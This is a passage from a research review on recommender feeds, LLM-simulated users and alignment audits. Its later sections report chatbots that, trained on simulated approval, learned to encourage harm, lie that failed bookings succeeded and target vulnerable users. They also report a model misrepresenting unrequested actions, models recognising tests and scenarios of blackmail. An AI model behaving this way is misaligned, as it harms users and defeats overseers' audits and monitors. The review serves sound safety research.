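Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 such posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before the experiment and the day after it ended.

Participants shown less of the hostile content felt 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more of it felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but these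 changes were no longer clearly detectable after the experiment.

This is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents for at least a day or so. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this result helps explain earlier mixed findings, because changing the ideological balance of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues note that some earlier experiments that increased exposure to the other party's views reduced polarisation and others increased it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans always become more entrenched when they see opposing articles, which is only one of these outcomes.

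Whether a recommender would learn to show hostile posts depends partly on how those posts affect engagement. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. This resembles Sparr's simulation, where a recommender could polarise users with almost no effect on the overall click rate. But an experiment with 1,256 people can't rule out small differences. In the increased-exposure experiment, participants reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference wasn't statistically significant. A platform that trains on billions of interactions could detect and exploit a much smaller gain.

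### Switching the algorithm on

The longest of these recent experiments, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found a change in opinions. It randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

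Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these attitudes. Neither change affected party identification or feelings towards the other party.

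The asymmetry probably arose because people began following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so people who had used the algorithm for years could switch it off and still see much of the content they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently to the same content. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry.

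This finding makes many earlier null results harder to interpret. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. But the experiment measured what happens when people stop using an algorithm, which may differ from what happens when they start. Milli and colleagues had raised a similar concern about algorithmic confounding in their own baseline, since the algorithm can influence whom people follow and therefore what appears in their chronological timeline.

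Many of the simulators also leave out the list of accounts a user follows, which carried some of the recommender's lasting effect on X. In RecSim's interest-evolution environment, for example, a recommendation has lasting effects on the user's interests and remaining time. A simulated user with no list of followed accounts could return to their old interests as soon as the recommender changed, while a real user would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had followed.

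The results for different groups offer a rough test of the theorists' rules. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, and Republicans and Independents accounted for most of the effect. If everyone moved a fixed fraction of the way towards what they saw, Democrats should have shifted more. The results fit Dean and Morgenstern's rule better, in which users move towards content they already like. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

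### Slow changes and small groups

Suppose a weekly session of slanted videos moves a person's opinion by 0.005 on Liu, Hu and colleagues' scale. Their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably miss a shift this small. If the shifts add up, the person moves 0.26 in a year, about a quarter of the whole scale. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total never exceeds 0.025. Measuring one session can't show whether changes keep accumulating or people are pulled back, and the theorists couldn't settle that question either.

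Recruiting enough people to detect smaller effects is expensive, because the sample size needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.005 instead of 0.02 takes 16 times as many participants, and Liu, Hu and colleagues already had trouble finding enough. Repeating the survey over several months, or giving both groups the same recommendations at the end, as Hohnhold's team did with ads, would give more information about whether changes last.

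Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of participants moved by 0.5, halfway across the scale, and nobody else moved, the average change would be 0.01, again too small to detect. Checking subgroups helps only if the researchers know which characteristic makes people susceptible and have enough participants with it. Liu, Hu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none. But only 1.12% of the histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel showed heavy far-right viewing, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 11. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could concentrate their bots on this group because a bot needs only a person's viewing record, but that record doesn't show the person's opinions.

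### Simulated predictions and human evidence

Researchers can compare a simulation's predictions with people's behavior more directly by using the same ranking rule for both. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a mathematical model this way, in simulations and in interactive experiments with hundreds of participants whose activity changed the rankings during the experiment. Such experiments include the feedback loop between users and rankings, which is missing when the recommendations are fixed. Most of the simulations described earlier have no matching experiment, so they have to be compared with the nearest available evidence.

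Studies with real users provide hardly any evidence about manipulation. In the YouTube and X experiments, researchers either set the slant themselves or compared an existing algorithm with a simpler feed. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to either a policy trained for long-term engagement or a myopic one and then measured how their preferences changed. The live test of SlateQ on YouTube did compare two such policies, but it measured only engagement.

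A null result on polarisation doesn't rule out that a recommender makes people easier to engage. It could do so by changing their taste in music, their patience or their interest in celebrity news, and a survey about political opponents wouldn't detect those changes. It could even make people less extreme, as Sparr's click-trained recommender did.

| Simulated prediction | Nearest human evidence | Comparison |
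|---|---|---|
| In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, a system's estimate of a taste strengthens that taste | Adomavicius and colleagues found that ratings move towards displayed predictions | Agree that estimates can influence ratings; runaway taste not tested |
| Aridor and colleagues' users narrow their own choices, and recommendations reduce the narrowing | Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots saw less partisan videos when they followed recommendations | Broadly agree, for partisan videos on YouTube |
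| Chaney and colleagues' recommenders make users too alike | None of these studies measured overlap between users | Not compared |
| Jiang and colleagues' users develop extreme interests after many recommendations | Liu, Hu and colleagues found little change in opinions after 23 minutes | Not compared over a long enough period |
| In averaging models, people move towards whatever they see | Gauthier and colleagues found little change among Democrats, despite a larger rise in conservative content | Tentative clash |
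| Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans become entrenched when they see opposing articles | Earlier experiments cited by Piccardi and colleagues found both more and less polarisation | Mixed |
| In the chocolate-and-kale environment, unsatisfying content lowers later engagement | Google's searchers clicked less on ads after seeing poor ones | Agree |
| Long-horizon training can teach a recommender to manipulate users | No experiment here varied the training horizon and measured preferences | Not compared |

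## How closely language models imitate users

Most of the simulated users described so far can only choose an item, rate it or leave. A language model can also read an argument, ask a question or complain, and recommender researchers have used such models as simulated users since 2023. Comparisons with real people show that these simulated users are usually too cooperative and are poor at predicting which arguments change someone's mind.

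### How a language model plays a user

The developer writes instructions that describe a person and what that person wants, then passes the model each message from the system under test. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RecUserSim*, built a typical simulator for conversational recommenders, such as an assistant that suggests restaurants. It has four main parts:

- *Persona.* The program draws the person's background, surroundings, tastes and habits of speech at random from prepared lists. A language model then corrects combinations that make no sense, such as someone who dislikes spicy food but prefers Sichuan cooking.
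- *Memory.* The program stores the persona and the conversation so far. If the recommender suggests something outside the person's known tastes and the language model judges that they would like it, the program adds it as a new preference.
- *Actions.* The model rates the recommender's last reply, then picks one or more of five actions: request a recommendation, clarify a preference, give feedback, ask about an item, or end the conversation. It then writes a message in the persona's style.
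- *Refinement.* A final step adjusts the message's level of detail, formality and sentence length to suit the persona.

The memory rule is a transition model, because it determines how the person's tastes change. In RecSim, a developer writes the transition model as a formula that anyone can inspect. Here the language model generates the changes, and a researcher can learn the rule behind them only by running the simulator many times.

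The simulated user also needs a goal. In tests of customer-service assistants, the goal might be to return one item and exchange another. In recommendation, a very specific goal is a problem because a simulated shopper who knows the right product can reveal it to the recommender. *SimRec* therefore tells its simulated shopper what need to satisfy, but not which product counts as correct.

### How developers test recommender simulators

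*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators of this kind. The earliest two on its list are RecAgent (2023), which had 50 simulated users and included their social relationships, and Agent4Rec (2024), which had a thousand and gave each one a memory of past interactions.

In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) added users' daily lives to the simulation. Their simulator, ContextSim, writes a schedule for each user, because someone preparing for a trip shops differently from someone who has just moved house. In one test, simulators had to identify the films a real person had interacted with. Half of the films were correct answers, so guessing would score 50%. RecAgent scored 58%, Agent4Rec 69% and ContextSim 82%. The researchers also asked GPT-4o how human the simulated behaviour looked, which is weaker evidence because one language model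 was judging another.

The most useful tests of ContextSim, a language-model simulator, involved real outcomes. For 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, its estimates of how many pages people visited tracked the real results better than those of the other simulators. The researchers then used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio rose from 0.521 to 0.589, compared with 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard offline accuracy score. So a language-model simulator can help a company increase engagement, but these tests didn't measure whether simulated users' tastes change as real users' tastes do.

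PsyBer-Agent models inner change explicitly by giving each user three numbers between 0 and 1, for mental reserve, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits their self-image. Satisfaction, for example, moves 35% of the way towards a target at each step, so a user at 0.4 with a target of 0.8 moves to 0.54. Real logs don't contain these numbers, so Zhang and colleagues reconstruct them by running logged clicks through the simulator's own equations. They acknowledge that a match between simulated and reconstructed states shows that the simulator is internally consistent, not that it describes human psychology.

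*RecUserSim* reports that its simulator's ratings of recommenders stayed similar when a different language model ran it. Results were less stable in the SimRec test mentioned earlier, where the recommender's final choice was correct 22.42% of the time with Kimi-K2.6 playing the shopper and 26.42% with GLM-5.1. That gap of 4 percentage points is larger than the 2.88-point improvement from training the recommender. The test involved no real shoppers, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

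### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people much more directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI customer-service agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a user normally played by a language model. The researchers had 451 people play the user instead, with three people for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, with 31 different simulators.

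They summarised the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four of the scores concern behaviour: communication style, how much information users give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each measured habit, with rate $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

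For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 (100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3). 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with simulated and real users at each level of task difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the same conversations. The researchers also scored separate groups of people against each other to find a realistic maximum score.

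| User | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Ratings | Agent's success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
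| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but its style and ratings were still far from human. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number in one message, while a real customer might give only a first name. When the agent made mistakes, people complained, while simulators politely tried something else.

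This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulators. GPT-5.1 also gave the agent higher ratings than people did, by 1.11 points for human-likeness and 0.83 points for willingness to use it again, on scales with only three to five options. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

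The index rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models, but more capable models in other families weren't reliably better at playing users. The main results go up to GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model. However, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate on τ-bench was between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users, compared with 63.6% with real users. The agent was based on GPT-5.5, yet the figure for real users is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with a GPT-5.2 agent. If the researchers reused that older figure, some of the gap comes from the better agent and not from the simulated users.

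One weakness of the index is that it compares averages, so identical simulated users could score 100 on behaviour if their habits matched the human average. It also gives the agent's success rate little weight. If a simulator raised that rate by 14 percentage points at every level of difficulty, its index would fall by only about 2.3 points. A developer who wants to know how an agent will perform should look at the success-rate component separately.

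The human side of the comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the participants played customers with assigned goals and had no order of their own to worry about. They all came from one mostly English-speaking US population.

### Which people do simulators resemble?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. Among the US participants, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

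The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among younger participants elsewhere, it was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore misjudge the agent's performance most for the people it already served badly.

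The way the researchers sorted tasks probably exaggerates these gaps somewhat. They defined difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with simulated users. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks landed in the hardest group by bad luck and would have looked easier in any new test. This doesn't explain why the gap was larger for AAVE speakers, because all the groups of users worked from the same pool of tasks.

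Simulated users also change what a developer learns from failures. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The failures with people usually came from the user's mistakes or misunderstandings. A developer who studied only failures with simulated users would spend less effort helping people who are confused or give incomplete answers.

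### Why agreement between simulators is weak evidence

Researchers can run several simulators and trust the results on which they agree, but this won't catch errors that all the simulators make. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured such shared errors in opinion surveys rather than conversations. Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors.

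Suppose 40% of people in one country support a policy, and three simulators estimate 58%, 60% and 62%. They agree closely and are all about 20 points too high. If they are also 20 points too high for a second country, where real support is 30%, they still correctly estimate the difference between the countries at 10 points.

In Zerhoudi's data, about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries. Disagreement was therefore a better warning sign of errors in those comparisons than of errors in a single country's figures. Zerhoudi also used real survey data to measure the shared error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

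This is encouraging for researchers who only want to compare two policies, provided the simulator's error is the same under both. A comparison between two honest assistants may still be accurate if simulated users are too patient with everyone, but a comparison that includes a pushy assistant won't be accurate if they are especially patient with that assistant.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes another way the error can differ between conditions. A researcher might test two health-coaching assistants on the same simulated 30-year-old man. The language model fills in details the persona leaves out, and those details can depend on what the assistant says. The two assistants may therefore end up talking to different simulated people, which can make the measured effect too large or too small. To detect this, a researcher can ask the simulated user about something the assistant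 couldn't have changed, such as his race, and check whether the answers differ between conditions. A fuller initial persona reduces the problem.

### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

In a study of preference change, a simulated user's resistance and willingness to leave help determine whether manipulation gets more clicks. The made-up recommender described earlier shows item B eleven times to make its user keener on item A. Over 30 steps, this plan gets an average of 16.07 clicks instead of 12 if the user never leaves. If each showing of B carries a 10% chance that the user leaves for good, the plan gets only 5.7 clicks, and the recommender does better by always showing A. A simulator whose users never leave would therefore reward a strategy that fails with real people.

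Simulated users can also be too hard to influence. In this example, manipulation is worthwhile only if each showing of B raises the chance of a click on A by at least about 0.007. If the chance rose by only 0.005 for simulated users, a learning system would have no reason to manipulate them, even if real people were easy to influence.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that language models imitating users sometimes accepted arguments that hadn't persuaded the real person and sometimes rejected arguments that had. They used r/ChangeMyView, the forum from the Zurich persuasion experiment, where people mark replies that changed their view. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then instructed eight models to act as the person who wrote the post and judge whether each reply had changed their mind.

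The models matched the real person's verdict between 54% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Half of the replies had succeeded, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of them and GLM-4.7 only about 32%. The models agreed with one another more than with the people, much as Zerhoudi's survey simulators made the same errors as one another.

All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict someone else's reaction instead of playing that person. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. A researcher could therefore make simulated users look gullible or stubborn with a seemingly trivial change to the instructions.

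People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new content, and the models by replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time on average, though there were only about 60 such replies. A system trained to persuade simulated users might therefore learn tactics that work on language models but not on people.

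The test was hard because the models saw only a post and a reply, with no information about the writer's background. A human stranger might not predict the outcome much better. But many simulated users are based on personas with similarly little detail, so the result is still a reason to doubt that they respond to persuasion as real people do.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied people deciding whether to spend their own money. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and 793 of these conversations ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages on the same scale, from resisting to deciding to buy.

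The simulator was nearly accurate for customers who eventually bought, but its simulated non-buyers were much too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. They seriously considered the purchase in 21.9% of their messages, compared with 40.1% for simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered buying 75% of the time and real ones 45%, so the simulation made pressure look more effective than it was.

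Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive made its average level of interest much more realistic, but it still failed to predict which customers would lose interest. It also became too reluctant when playing customers who did buy. The study compared only messages that customers sent, so it measured resistance but not whether customers stopped replying.

### Training simulators on human conversations

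Changing the instructions has had mixed results elsewhere too. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the gaps between groups by telling simulated users to be less polite. But when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human and others less human.

Another approach is to train a model to write the human side of a conversation. Early results were poor. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised in playing users or imitating people, and they scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following a complicated role rather than to realistic behaviour.

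Phan and colleagues first trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to predict people's next messages in real conversations. They then added data in which people explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

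With simulators trained to imitate users, the agent's success rate on τ-bench came within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure, while ordinary language models were off by at least 14.9 points. Phan and colleagues also trained agents with MIMESIS as the user. In tests with nine simulators new to both groups, these agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This shows that the training carries over to other simulated users, but it is weaker evidence that the training carries over to people, because simulators can share errors.

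Other researchers reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from a person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a reply could have come from a particular real user, given that user's history. Their simulator outperformed those trained with earlier methods on chat and Reddit discussions, in both human and automatic evaluations.

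A simulator trained against a judge can learn to fool the judge instead of becoming more realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that training against a fixed judge could make simulated conversations easier to distinguish from real ones. Repeatedly retraining the judge as the simulator improved narrowed the gap between simulated and real conversations but did not close it.

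Better imitation of conversations may not be enough for research on manipulation. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a collection of shopping conversations between people and AI, is unusual because it includes both good and bad recommenders, as Chen describes. This lets researchers check whether a simulator reacts realistically to a system that treats its users badly. A comparable test of preference change would need people's opinions before and after talking to assistants that tried to influence them and assistants that didn't. Ordinary chat logs don't show whether people still believed what they typed a week later.

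## Alignment tests that use simulated users

Alignment researchers use simulated users in two kinds of test. In a training experiment, a chatbot learns from simulated users' reactions, and researchers check whether it learns to manipulate those users. This can show how a model might acquire a bad habit. In an audit, researchers look for bad habits that a finished chatbot already has by having it talk to simulated users, without training it on the conversations.

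### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

In their 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four environments:

- *Therapy-talk.* The user describes a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and likes replies that support it.
- *Booking-assistance.* The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
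- *Action-advice.* The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may then rate the chatbot more highly.
- *Political-questions.* The user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that mostly behaved well at the start. Another language model played the user and rated the replies. Using the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, the researchers trained the chatbot to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

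Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, the chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use, and sometimes explained how to do so. In booking-assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. These tactics appeared by chance in some replies, and the ratings reinforced them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

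The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot behaved no worse than with short horizons. The experiment therefore shows that short-term approval can reward manipulation, but it provides little evidence about the slower manipulation that long-horizon recommenders learned in simulation.

### Targeting a vulnerable minority

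Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They argue that such feedback is plausible from a small minority of users, and that this is enough to teach a chatbot harmful behavior. To test this, they made only some therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everybody else appropriate advice.

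This defence depends on the chatbot being able to recognise gameable users. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's approval by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. If 2% of users are gameable, giving the harmful reply to everybody lowers average approval by 0.48, while giving it only to gameable users raises the average by 0.01. If the chatbot instead targets everyone who shows a cue that 90% of gameable users show, average approval rises only if fewer than about 1.8% of the other users show that cue too.

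The cues in the experiment were very reliable. The researchers had a language model describe each gameable user in a way that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and every other user as independent. Targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't mark gameable users as gullible, so other consistent differences between users can also lead to targeting. Cues in real conversations are probably less reliable.

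The defence is weaker for action-advice, because Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. It isn't needed for booking-assistance, because no user can see the error.

### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, but even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot remained almost as harmful in therapy-talk. It did do better on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

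The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking-assistance test, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

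Standard benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the scores didn't change. These benchmarks can't detect behaviour that depends on a cue they never present.

When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, the trained chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

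### Later training experiments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them, and training reinforced the winning message. Another model then checked the messages for harmful content, such as false claims about a product.

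Under each of two training methods, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the relative increases are large because such content was initially rare. In the largest, 188.6%, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. That method's one exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%. This match supports using simulated customers to judge sales writing. The share of descriptions with false claims had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, too little to explain a gain of six percentage points, so the result doesn't support the idea that deception sells.

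Developers now routinely train assistants on simulated users to make them more capable. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that practises persuasion. Some simulated users may be too easy to please. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user was about equally pleased with an agent that delivered image files and one that delivered only the prompts for making them. Training on such approval could teach an assistant to do less while sounding just as helpful. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of the same problem and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

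### How an audit works

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates conversations between simulated users and the AI model being tested, called the target. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the target for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess all of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5.

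Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each of 181 seeds with two auditors, for a total of 362 conversations per target. Three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the choice of seeds. The scores don't estimate how often a model deceives real users.

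The auditor and its instructions can also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an audit elicits can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

### Making audits more realistic

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To make tests harder to recognise, Petri 2.0 uses more detailed seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that some models missed them. A model could therefore get a lower misbehaviour score because it didn't notice the opportunity.

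In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of each message. The auditor revised each version twice using criticism from a copy of the target, which then picked the version that looked most like real use.

To test realism, a copy of the target model was given one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of these comparisons in which it picked the audit, and would be 50% if it couldn't tell the two apart.

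| Target | Ordinary audit | Refined audit | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Increase |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Increase |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Decrease |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Increase |

A model asked to compare the refined audits with real conversations could still easily identify the audits. Refinement also changed what the audits tested, because it replaced blunt demands with gradual ones. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was mostly drastic action, such as emailing a regulator about obvious wrongdoing, and the refined audits no longer provoked it. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when a simulated user announced a harmful plan, but often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Both Claude models also tended to give in when a sympathetic user pushed back once. Unrealistic users can therefore make a model look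 either better or worse than it is.

More natural wording alone isn't enough to keep a model from recognizing a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes giving Petri a tool that wrote more realistic user messages for sycophancy audits. The complete conversations were no harder to identify as tests, because their harmful scenarios and odd structure still made them recognizable.

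### Do models act differently when they recognise a test?

Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. Anthropic, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), said it withheld the full results from scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime because the model did this so often. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. Asking a model to pick out the test probably gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question makes the model look for clues.

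Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic studied this by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. According to the company's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations. Suppressing these representations provides better evidence than comparing a realistic audit with an unrealistic one, because the scenarios stay the same.

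In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour were again modest. In another experiment, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target models cheated on their tasks about as often as before.

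So far, models seem to behave somewhat better when they recognise a test, but not enough to make audits useless. But most of this evidence concerns cheating and misuse, so the effect on manipulation of users could be different. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test recognition, and notes that many of the evaluators come from the same model family as the target, so they may share its blind spots.

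### Starting from real conversations

Researchers can avoid much of the artificiality by starting from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) let an auditor take over partway through real sessions with AI agents. The continuations looked about as realistic as the original sessions. In 900 audits, no target stated outright that it was being tested, though some said they suspected it.

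*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether chatbots reinforce delusions. It has 16 invented cases, each with 12 turns in which a user's delusion escalates. Judge models score whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps the user do something harmful or suggests getting help.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave newer models 589 excerpts and asked for a reply at each of the user's turns. A judge model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming that the user's ideas had grand significance.

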